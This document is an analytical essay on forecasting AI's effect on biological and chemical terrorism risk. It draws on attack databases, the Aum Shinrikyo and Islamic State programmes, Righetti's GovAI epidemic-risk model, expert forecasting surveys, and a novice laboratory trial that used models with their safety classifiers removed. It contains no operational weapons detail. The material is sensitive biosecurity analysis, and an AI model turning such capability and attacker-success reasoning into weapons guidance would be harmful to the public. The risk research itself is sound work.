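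There is also some direct evidence that skill matters. In an earlier edition of START's data on individual perpetrators, people with more education were more likely to succeed in using a chemical or biological agent, according to the National Academies. But the level of education was known for only 84 people, and most perpetrators in the data had pursued chemicals. Binder's data provide contrary evidence. Only one of the 12 criminals whose plots each killed at least five people was known to have an advanced education, and together the 12 killed 203 people. If AI mainly supplies what a degree would, it may matter more for sophisticated weapons than for the crude ones that have killed people.

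### Groups that considered both

The best way to separate difficulty from preference is to look at people who wanted both kinds of weapon. Of the 541 individuals in START's data, 416 pursued or used chemical agents and 245 biological ones, so at least 120 must have done both or belonged to a group that did. Biological agents appear in the records of 45% of these individuals but in only 22% of events. Interest in biological weapons therefore seems much more common than the count of attacks suggests.

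Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case because it had the same money, leaders and willingness to kill for both its chemical and biological programmes. By the National Academies' count it carried out 16 chemical attacks, and its sarin attacks in the mid-1990s killed 14 people and injured more than 1,000. All ten of its biological attempts failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses insiders' accounts to examine the difficulties the cult met in both programmes. Danzig said that a trained person making chemical weapons follows "the recipe", and CNAS reports that the study found chemical weapons more viable and accessible than biological ones.

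Aum Shinrikyo kept attempting biological attacks, so a preference for chemical weapons can't explain why the biological attempts failed. The case is strong evidence that biological weapons were harder to use successfully, at least for this group in the 1990s. Yet the ratio of chemical to biological attacks was only 1.6 to 1, far below the ratio in the whole database, which suggests that the difficulty hardly reduced the number of attempts. Better technical help might therefore not lead a group as determined as Aum to make many more attacks, but it could make those attacks much more dangerous. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* observes that analysts have paid far less attention to the failed biological programme than to the chemical attacks, even though there are few other cases from which to judge the risk.

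Islamic State's record is harder to interpret. When it seized Mosul in 2014, it took over the university's laboratories and used them for a weapons programme. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that the committee in charge of making the group's weapons had a monthly budget of over $1 million and hundreds of people worked on chemical weapons, including recruits from abroad. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* lists eight substances that the group developed, including two toxins, ricin and botulinum toxin. It says the group successfully turned two substances into weapons, but these did not include either toxin. Members also explored anthrax. UN News reports no evidence that the group used anthrax or another biological agent in any attack.

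Islamic State had money, laboratories, territory and no apparent moral objection, but its biological work came to almost nothing. Lack of skill may be the reason. Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State’s Chemical Weapons Efforts*, argues that even its chemical work was fairly basic. Its mustard agent was low-grade, and no public evidence showed that it had made a nerve agent. Coalition forces also captured a leading figure in the programme in 2016 and bombed its sites, which would have disrupted any slow project.

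The other possibility is that disease was of no use to Islamic State on the battlefield. In Mosul, the group used chemicals to halt enemy advances by forcing soldiers to take protective measures. Soldiers react to a gas cloud at once, but they may take days to fall ill from an infection. Strack found that the psychological and harassing effect of the chemical attacks was far greater than their lethality, and that small drones later served much the same purpose more cheaply. If this was the main reason the group used chemicals rather than disease, an AI system that gave it excellent advice on biological weapons in 2015 would have changed little on the battlefield. Such advice might have mattered more for attacks abroad, where the group had different aims.

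Islamic State's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had made a similar choice. From October 2006 it added chlorine to vehicle bombs, although Strack concludes that this made them no more lethal. The chlorine frightened people, but it also drew the attention of American forces, who hunted down those responsible. The attacks stopped in 2007 after the arrest of a leader. Islamic State returned to chlorine seven years later despite these results. Groups evidently use chemicals for reasons other than killing efficiently, so the number of chemical attacks is a poor measure of how many people would choose a weapon that could kill thousands.

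*Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) reaches a compatible conclusion from a larger set of cases. Among 140 insurgent groups active from 1998 to 2012, those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. The paper interprets such attacks as a sign that a group is willing to break taboos to shock people. The finding is a correlation, and attacks on cultural sites may reflect something else, such as a group's size or general violence. But if the interpretation is right, these groups want a weapon that people notice and attribute to them, so a covert release that doctors mistake for a natural outbreak would be a poor choice even if it became easy.

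The chemical count for Islamic State is uncertain. Strack uses 76 reported incidents in Iraq and Syria, many of which nobody has independently verified. IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) specifies no agent for 31 of the 76. The UN team confirmed at least 13 attacks in Iraq and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Depending on which list a forecaster uses, this group could add from 13 to 76 attacks to the total for chemical attacks.

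### Contagion and the police

A contagious disease can infect the attacker's own side. According to the National Academies, terrorists avoid unconventional weapons partly because they fear harming themselves and losing supporters, although many groups with supporters have pursued chemical weapons anyway. Islamic State was trying to govern the places where it fought, so an epidemic there would have infected its own fighters and subjects.

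Fear of contagion can't explain much of the gap in START's figures, because about half of the biological events involved toxins. It could still explain why so few people have tried to start an epidemic. If so, lower technical barriers would lead to more attacks with ricin and similar agents, but most groups would still avoid contagious ones. A forecast of catastrophe therefore depends largely on the rare exceptions, who don't mind killing their own side or, like the students of R.I.S.E., want to kill nearly everyone.

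Police may also stop a larger share of biological plots than of chemical ones. Binder doesn't give the share for each kind of agent, but a difference could arise if biological plots take longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that police discover 5% of active plots each month, and that a chemical plot takes three months and a biological one 18. About 86% of the chemical plots would reach an attack, compared with 40% of the biological ones. The ratio between those rates is 2.2, close to the 2.45 in START's data, even though every plotter in the example is competent.

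AI's effect would then depend on whether it saved time. Shortening the biological plots from 18 months to nine would raise the share that reached an attack from 40% to 63%. Making the work more reliable but no faster would have no effect in this example, because no plots fail for technical reasons. In reality, slow work also tends to be unreliable, so the two explanations are difficult to tell apart from counts of plots and attacks.

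### Why easier may still mean rare

AI may help with chemistry as well as biology, in which case the ratio of chemical to biological attacks need not change much. The National Academies thought in 2024 that terrorists had little incentive to design new toxic chemicals with AI, because other highly toxic ones were more readily available. The same reasoning applies to a would-be poisoner choosing between an industrial chemical and a pathogen. Making pathogens easier to produce may not lead them to choose one, unless they want an effect that only a pathogen can have.

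The record since 1990 partly tests the idea that easier biology means more biological attacks. Biotechnology has become cheaper and more widespread over that time, yet the biological attacks START has recorded since 2011 have involved only toxins. The biological share of all events has also barely changed, from 21% in an earlier edition (107 of about 517, according to NDU Press, 2018) to 22% now. This is evidence against a simple link between technology and attacks. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might supply some of the hands-on skill that Aum lacked, which cheaper equipment doesn't provide.

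Terrorists rarely use chemical weapons. Asal and colleagues count 433 CBRN incidents among 181,691 terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24%. Yet about half of chemical plots lead to an attack, which suggests that many violent people could obtain a crude chemical weapon. Most of them choose guns or bombs instead. If biological weapons became as accessible as chemical ones, and no more attractive, they would probably still be used in only a tiny share of terrorist incidents.

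A forecaster can reasonably infer that biological attacks have been harder to carry out than chemical ones, and that making them easier would lead to more of them. The chemical record supports a two- to fourfold rise better than a rise of eightfold or more. But most of the extra attacks would probably involve toxins, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the same multiplier to epidemics.

### Deaths

CBRN agents killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845 in the 35 years covered by START's main database. In 65 of the 284 attacks (about 23%), the agent is known to have killed someone. The true toll is probably higher, because public information doesn't establish the number of deaths in 28 attacks. Still, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have about 183 times the recorded death toll of all the attacks combined.

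Chemicals can kill on a larger scale than this. An industrial accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 3,700 people, and Jim Jones's People's Temple poisoned more than 900 of its own members in 1978, before START's record begins. But hundreds of attempts by terrorists and insurgents, some of them well funded, have not come close to the toll at Bhopal. Accessible unconventional weapons have not led to the mass death that many people feared.

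Part of the reason is that unconventional weapons are generally harder to make or acquire the larger their intended effects, as START explains. That constraint is weaker for a contagious disease because its victims spread it. If attacks like those in START's database became twice as frequent but no deadlier on average, about 16 more people would die each year. The chemical record provides no comparable estimate for an attack that starts an epidemic.

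## Splitting the forecast into capability, intent and outcome

To start an epidemic, an attacker has to want one, be able to make and release a pathogen, and choose a pathogen that spreads. A forecaster can estimate these things separately and multiply them:

annual chance of an epidemic ≈ people who could attack × share of them who try each year × chance that a release spreads

Splitting the forecast is useful because AI may affect capability, intent and outcome differently. If AI makes more people capable of an attack without making more people want one, history can still help estimate intent even if it no longer helps estimate capability.

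Righetti built a model of this kind at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. It covers attackers who engineer a virus, alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years, whereas most of the forecasts discussed so far set the threshold at ten times as many deaths. The model leaves out accidents, states and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so it does not estimate all biological risk.

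### The baseline estimates

The model divides potential attackers into three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives the central estimates, assuming no further help from AI. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
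|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do both | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.66% | 0.30% | 0.05% |

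The numbers of people are the most solid part. Righetti started from American data on degrees and scaled them up to the world.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle to recreate a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. When he wrote, he knew of no public study measuring how well novices do. One earlier assessment by 12 experts put the chance of success at 55% to 75% for skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers that imply about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates.

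He also tried error rates from other kinds of work. If the job has 14 hard steps and each goes wrong about as often as a surgical operation does (3%), an expert would finish 65% of the time. With a general error rate for complex tasks (16%), the expert would finish 9% of the time. Measuring the effect of AI directly is also difficult. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts found it hard to set credible baselines, partly because biological data are noisy and the work relies on tacit knowledge.

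The chance of success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past plots, checked against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership, that 32% of those who put in a month would last three months and 8% would last a year. The median survey answer gave STEM graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. On these estimates, almost two thirds of the expected successes come from people who would persist for at least a year. AI that helped only the most persistent would therefore add fairly little to the total. To raise it a lot, AI would have to work for people who now give up after three to six months.

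"Outside the laboratory" covers getting materials, setting up somewhere to work, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti takes his lower limit for the success rate from recorded plots against American presidents since the Second World War, 2 of 32 of which (6%) injured the target. His upper limit comes from sophisticated heists, 18 of 23 of which (78%) succeeded. His summary table labels almost the same percentages as the share of people who would be caught, but he uses them as success rates in his calculation. Righetti also mentions raising the rate to 50% for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, though the table of estimates has 26% for the two less trained groups. Using 50% for both would raise the total risk by about a fifth, because most of the baseline risk comes from the PhDs.

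Righetti estimates the chance that a release spreads at about 20%, with a 90% range of 10% to 40%. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds up.

He uses natural epidemics to estimate the number of deaths, and settles on an average of 2.5 million. Most of the sources he compares imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so the average depends heavily on a few enormous epidemics.

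### Why the medians don't multiply

Adding the last row of the table gives about a 1% chance of an attack each year. If 20% of attacks lead to an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.2%. The reported figure is 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

The reported 0.15% is the median, or middle result, of a simulation. A computer draws a value for each term from the range around its estimate, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median result can differ from the product of the terms' medians. Suppose the annual chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 1.2%, and the chance of spread is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 25%. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.2%, but the median of the nine possible products is 0.12%.

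The gap seems to arise mainly because the table mixes medians with averages. Multiplying 20 million STEM graduates by 1% and 26% gives 52,000 capable people, not 100,000. The larger number looks like an average over the simulation, pulled up by a few very high draws. The central estimates in the first three rows alone give 19,500 capable PhDs, 52,000 capable STEM graduates and 26,000 capable others, which puts the annual chance of an attack at 0.77% and of an epidemic at 0.15%. The exact match is partly luck, because the model adds three groups together and the median of a sum is usually not the sum of the medians.

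A forecaster giving a single probability for next year should use the average of the rates she thinks possible, rather than the median. A 10% chance that the true rate is 1% contributes as much risk as certainty that it is 0.1%. If the simulated rates roughly follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the reported range, their average is close to 0.4%. A forecaster who accepts all of Righetti's inputs should therefore probably give a probability more than twice his headline figure.

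### Where the historical record enters

Past terrorism matters most to the estimate of intent, which Righetti defines as spending at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. He compares several kinds of evidence, with rates given per million people a year.

| Evidence | Rate | How he uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic weapon | About 0.01 | Estimate for STEM graduates |
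| Plots to assassinate an American president | 0.1 | Roughly as common as epidemic terrorism |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 | Probably more than ten times too high |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 | Probably more than ten times too high |
| People with relevant extreme beliefs, times the share who act | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower limit |
| Survey answers about STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper limit |
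| Survey answers about biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | Upper limit |

The highest survey answers are hard to believe. A rate of 100 per million would mean that 2,000 STEM graduates each year spend a month or more working on an epidemic weapon.

The first row depends on judging, for each past case, whether the people involved would have wanted a contagious virus if they could have had one. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a database for the project, found about two cases that fit. Aum Shinrikyo was the strong one, and the six doubtful ones included R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and Islamic State. All four are organisations, and at least three are too large for the model, which covers people acting alone or in very small groups. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State also steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread. Counting all seven cases instead of only Aum Shinrikyo changes the estimate by a factor of seven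 before the forecaster makes any other choice.

A list of individuals has the same problem. Righetti looked at 15 people whom another researcher had studied for their wish to destroy humanity or large parts of it, and thought about three were close matches: Ted Kaczynski, who sent mail bombs to bring down industrial society; Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo; and Eric Harris, a school shooter who wrote about hating humanity. He adds Bruce Ivins, but Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine research, and someone with that motive may not have wanted a pandemic.

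The arithmetic also seems to contain mistakes. Righetti turns two cases in 30 years into two per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But 20 million STEM graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, which would give 0.003 per million. In an appendix, he also gets 0.01 from 13 individuals in START's database who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin, assuming that about half had a degree.

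The error in the assassination figure is larger. The main text divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years and gets roughly 0.1 per million. But about 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years is 14 billion person-years, so the rate should be one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix gives this lower rate, and the figure in the main text is about 40 times too high.

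This could change the headline result a good deal. The model's intent rate for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, is about midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint between 0.01 and the corrected 0.0025 is 0.005. If the rates for the other groups fell in proportion, the annual chance of an epidemic would drop from 0.15% to about 0.025%. The appendix concludes that the overall rate is one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which would lower the chance to about 0.005%. The appendix may preserve an earlier version of the estimate, and Righetti had reasons to go above the raw counts, mainly that many plots never become public, but the document still contains two intent rates that differ by a factor of 30.

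The higher rates can be checked against the number of recorded attempts. If they apply to everyone in each group, capable or not, they imply 18 attempts by STEM graduates in 30 years. START's data include six or seven people who may have had degrees, which would mean that roughly one in three attempts became public. If only the two closest analogues count, the share would be one in nine. Neither share is implausible, given how much the databases miss.

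For biology PhDs, the same calculation gives between one and two attempts in 30 years. At that rate, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no attempts, so the record provides little evidence on whether 0.3 per million is right, and less than it does for the other estimates. Yet this estimate affects the result most, because PhDs account for two thirds or more of the baseline risk.

### What changes when AI helps

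Righetti's AI scenario requires that, in a randomised trial, STEM graduates with AI are 10 percentage points more likely than those without it to make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. It also requires that AI help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, plans by teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

He raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and to 1% for everyone else. He leaves operational success unchanged. Better planning should raise it, but the newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who could succeed without help, and he assumes these effects roughly cancel.

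He also doubles the intent rate for STEM graduates and for others, reasoning that more people may try once they know AI makes success more likely. The annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

The next table uses the central estimates to separate the two changes. The first three columns of figures show the annual chance of an attack by each group.

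| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| AI raises ability only | 1.17% | 1.72% | 0.52% | 0.68% |
| AI also doubles intent in the less trained groups | 1.17% | 3.43% | 1.04% | 1.13% |

If AI affected only ability, the risk would rise by a factor of four to five instead of about seven. Nearly half of the increase in the scenario comes from the assumption about intent, for which there is no direct evidence. That assumption also weakens the original case for splitting up the forecast, because if making attacks easier makes more people want to attack, the old record of intent is out of date too, though perhaps less so than the record of ability.

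Doubling is a guess, but some increase seems likely. A person who expects to spend a year on a 1% chance of success has little reason to begin, and may well choose a gun or a bomb instead. Someone who expects a 20% chance after three months might decide differently. The historical rate therefore counts people willing to try something that looked nearly hopeless, and may miss others who would have tried if it had looked feasible.

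In Righetti's sensitivity tests, raising capability and intent together increases expected deaths far more than raising either alone. Raising laboratory success for STEM graduates to 10%, with everything else at baseline, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their rate of intent to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both brings the total above 100,000.

AI also shifts most of the risk away from PhDs, who account for about three quarters of the baseline risk in the table but only a fifth in the full AI scenario. The table assumes that PhDs are ten times more inclined to attack than STEM graduates. If the two groups were equally inclined, the baseline risk of an epidemic would fall by two thirds, to about 0.05%, while the risk with AI would fall only to about 0.9%. AI would then multiply the risk by 19 instead of seven. A forecaster who thinks experts are very unlikely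 to become terrorists should therefore be less worried about the present and expect AI to increase the risk by a larger factor.

The last two terms, spread and deaths, stay the same in this scenario. In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps identify a virus likely to cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19. Righetti then raises the chance of spread to 30% and average deaths to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. The history of terrorism provides almost no evidence about the changes to spread and deaths.

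### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft, gave their own range for each term, and then gave an overall estimate, which didn't have to match what their inputs implied. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on the review and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's reasoning.

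The median reviewer put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, rising to 0.6% in the AI scenario, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. The online summary of Righetti's report presents 0.1% and 0.6% as his own estimates, but the full report attributes them to the reviewers. The experts alone estimated 0.2%, rising to 0.6%, so they thought AI would triple the risk, whereas Righetti thought AI would multiply it by seven.

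This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read his reasoning and seen his numbers before giving theirs, which probably drew their answers towards his. They also disagreed more than the medians show, and for some terms two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions using similar models.

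The reviewers disagreed about intent in ways that counting more cases would not easily settle. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicals, for example because they tend to do better financially, and two argued the opposite. One thought the experience of Covid-19 would put people off biological weapons. Another thought that cuts to science funding in the United States might be making scientists angrier. The superforecasters' range for intent among STEM graduates was about three times as high as Righetti's.

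The reviewers also questioned the model's outcome terms, which give every group the same chance of starting an epidemic once it has released a virus. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this chance depended on training. If biologists are better at choosing and handling a virus, the model understates the danger from PhDs relative to everyone else, and so probably overstates how much AI adds to the risk by helping novices only with laboratory work.

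### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. People who manage a difficult laboratory task are probably unusually skilled or determined, so they should also be better than average at the rest of the plan.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 graduates are exceptional and have a 60% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 60% chance of succeeding outside it. The other 990 have chances of 0.4% and 20%. Overall, about 1% succeed in the laboratory and about 20% would succeed outside it. Multiplying these averages predicts that two people in 1,000 would do both. The correct number is 4.4, because most of those who succeed in the laboratory are exceptional. The mistake halves the estimated risk with only two steps, and the error can grow as a model adds more.

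Righetti warned the reviewers about this and adjusted operational success upwards by judgement, without a formal correlation, to keep the model simple. At least one reviewer didn't know how to make the adjustment because the two kinds of success were "too intertwined". Ability and intent may also be linked. People who know they could succeed may be more willing to try, but people with advanced training may be less willing because they tend to have steady work and a good income. The model's higher intent rate for PhDs assumes the first effect is stronger.

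### Waves of imitation

The model uses one intent rate for an average year, but interest in a kind of attack tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and individuals with no group connections carried out half of them. Righetti suggests that heavy news coverage of a new virus, or one attack that inspires others, could similarly make epidemic terrorism more popular. Covid-19 got about as much publicity as a virus could, and it doesn't appear to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, though individuals may respond differently.

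A forecaster can easily miss a wave that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that the intent rate is normally 0.01 per million, and that an event raises it sharply for a year or two an average of once every 50 years. A 30-year record would have about a 55% chance of containing no such event. From such a record, the forecaster would estimate 0.01, which would be right in most years but far too low when the risk was greatest. If AI had made many more people capable by then, the higher rate would also apply to a much larger group.

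### Attempts that never became public

The model multiplies its terms, so doubling the intent rate for every group doubles the chance of an epidemic. This makes unseen plots a serious problem, since some experts believe that ricin attempts in the United States are more than 30 times as common as public cases suggest. If Righetti's intent rates were too low by a factor of 30, the annual chance of an epidemic would be 4.5% even without AI. Multiplying his rates by 30 would overcorrect, though, because he already allows for some unreported attempts.

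Counting more plots should also lower the estimated success rate, but the GovAI model doesn't lower it automatically because its success rates come mostly from expert judgement about how hard the work is. A forecaster who learned of many more secret attempts would have to lower the rates by hand, because none of them had led to an epidemic.

How far to lower these estimates depends on how long such attempts have been feasible. Synthetic biology has existed as a field for only about 20 years. At 4.5% a year, the chance of 20 years without an epidemic is about 41%, so the absence of one would justify only a modest reduction, and most of the increase in intent would remain in the forecast. Righetti thinks government agencies with access to private information have more ways to narrow the estimate of intent than outside researchers do.

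## Asking experts for forecasts conditional on AI capabilities

Righetti built his estimate from separate judgements about ability, intent and spread. A quicker method is to ask forecasters for the final probability twice, first as things stand and then assuming AI has reached some stated level. The second answer is a conditional forecast. The forecasters don't have to agree about when AI will reach that level, only about what would follow if it did, and others can check later whether the condition was met.

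The Forecasting Research Institute has run two surveys of this kind. In the first, in 2025, the median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold if AI did well enough on a certain test. AI did that well within months, but when the institute surveyed another group later that year, the median forecast was the same as the first survey's baseline.

### The 2025 survey

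Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

The median expert's forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Some other capabilities raised the forecast by about as much, and the generalists' results were similar.

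These experts were better qualified than the biorisk specialists in the 2022 tournament. About 78% had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the institute recruited partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity and from think tanks that work on biosecurity, so the sample may lean towards people who already take the risk seriously.

The two medians are easier to interpret if we imagine one forecaster who holds both. Her baseline is an average over the futures she thinks possible:

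baseline = p × (risk if the condition holds) + (1 − p) × (risk if it doesn't)

where p is the chance that the condition holds. With a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5%, p can't be above 20%, because at 20% the first term already equals 0.3% and leaves no risk at all for the other futures. If p is 10%, the risk without the condition is about 0.17%. So this forecaster must think the test result is fairly unlikely. If she learns that it has happened, and learns nothing else, she should raise her forecast to 1.5%.

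The experts' answers to another scenario are a reason not to take these numbers too literally. When Williams and colleagues asked them to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. That is slightly lower than the median for the test result, even though a good test score is at best indirect evidence that anyone can make a virus. Some experts may have reasoned that an AI so good at troubleshooting would also help professionals. But many may have had a rough figure of 1% or 2% in mind for a world where AI has become dangerous, and given it for quite different scenarios.

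The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In one version of the influenza scenario, AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and prevent users from bypassing the models' safety rules, while major economies require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Under these conditions, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The conditions are demanding, since they would no longer hold if one company released an equally capable model for anyone to download. It's also slightly odd that the median stayed above the baseline, because screening orders would hinder attackers whether or not they use AI.

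### How forecasters misjudged AI progress

Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory problems and was developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. After the survey, Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio, which helped develop the test, to compare AI models with the human teams. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. They think AI has probably also met another of the survey's conditions, which concerned long written answers to questions about biological threats.

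Forecasters made the same kind of mistake in the 2022 tournament. Four of its questions on AI progress have resolved. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

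Each of these outcomes was between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes weren't independent. General progress in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The evidence still favours the experts on how fast AI improves, but it barely helps show which group is better at judging epidemics, because accuracy in the tournament had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk.

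The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters underestimated AI's performance on tests but overestimated a technology that people had to build and run. A few questions can't establish a general pattern, but forecasters made a similar error about AI in the laboratory.

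### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone through a set of tasks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

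The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stand in for building a virus. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with it (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result is strong evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose that 6% of novices would succeed without AI. Four successes in 77 would then be about 250,000 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it raised the success rate to 27%, the median forecaster's prediction. But they would be only about eight times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate to 12%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling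 of the odds.

A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. Righetti's AI scenario required a 10-point improvement with a virus about as complex as influenza, which is generally considered harder to build than the harmless virus in the trial. So the models of mid-2025 very probably did not meet his condition, at least for people like the trial's participants working for eight weeks.

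AI did seem to help a little with the individual steps. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks participants attempted, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

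### Why a high test score didn't help novices more

The models in the trial included o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the test, so the difference between the test and laboratory results needs explaining. Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants using AI often received wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and they chose the correct materials for it at about the same rate as people without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

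The participants may also have used AI poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. More skilled users might have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more were more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this.

The trial could overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately, which made the work easier. But an attacker might have longer than eight weeks, and people may have become better at using AI since the trial. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that nobody yet knows in which direction such trials err. The organiser also stresses that the trial directly covers only one kind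 of threat, a novice doing laboratory work. The trial didn't include the biology PhDs who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

Righetti was a senior author of the trial and a co-author of the 2025 survey, so these sources are less independent than they may look. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The organisers registered their main measure in advance and kept the assessors blind to the groups, which would have made it hard for anyone to steer the result.

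### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median predictions were between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
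| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But judging by the ratio of each group's median forecasts with and without AI, the virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for completing the three core tasks is also about 1.3, although its range is wide enough to include both predictions. So the virologists may have misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, and with only 17 virologists, a few different answers could have moved their medians substantially.

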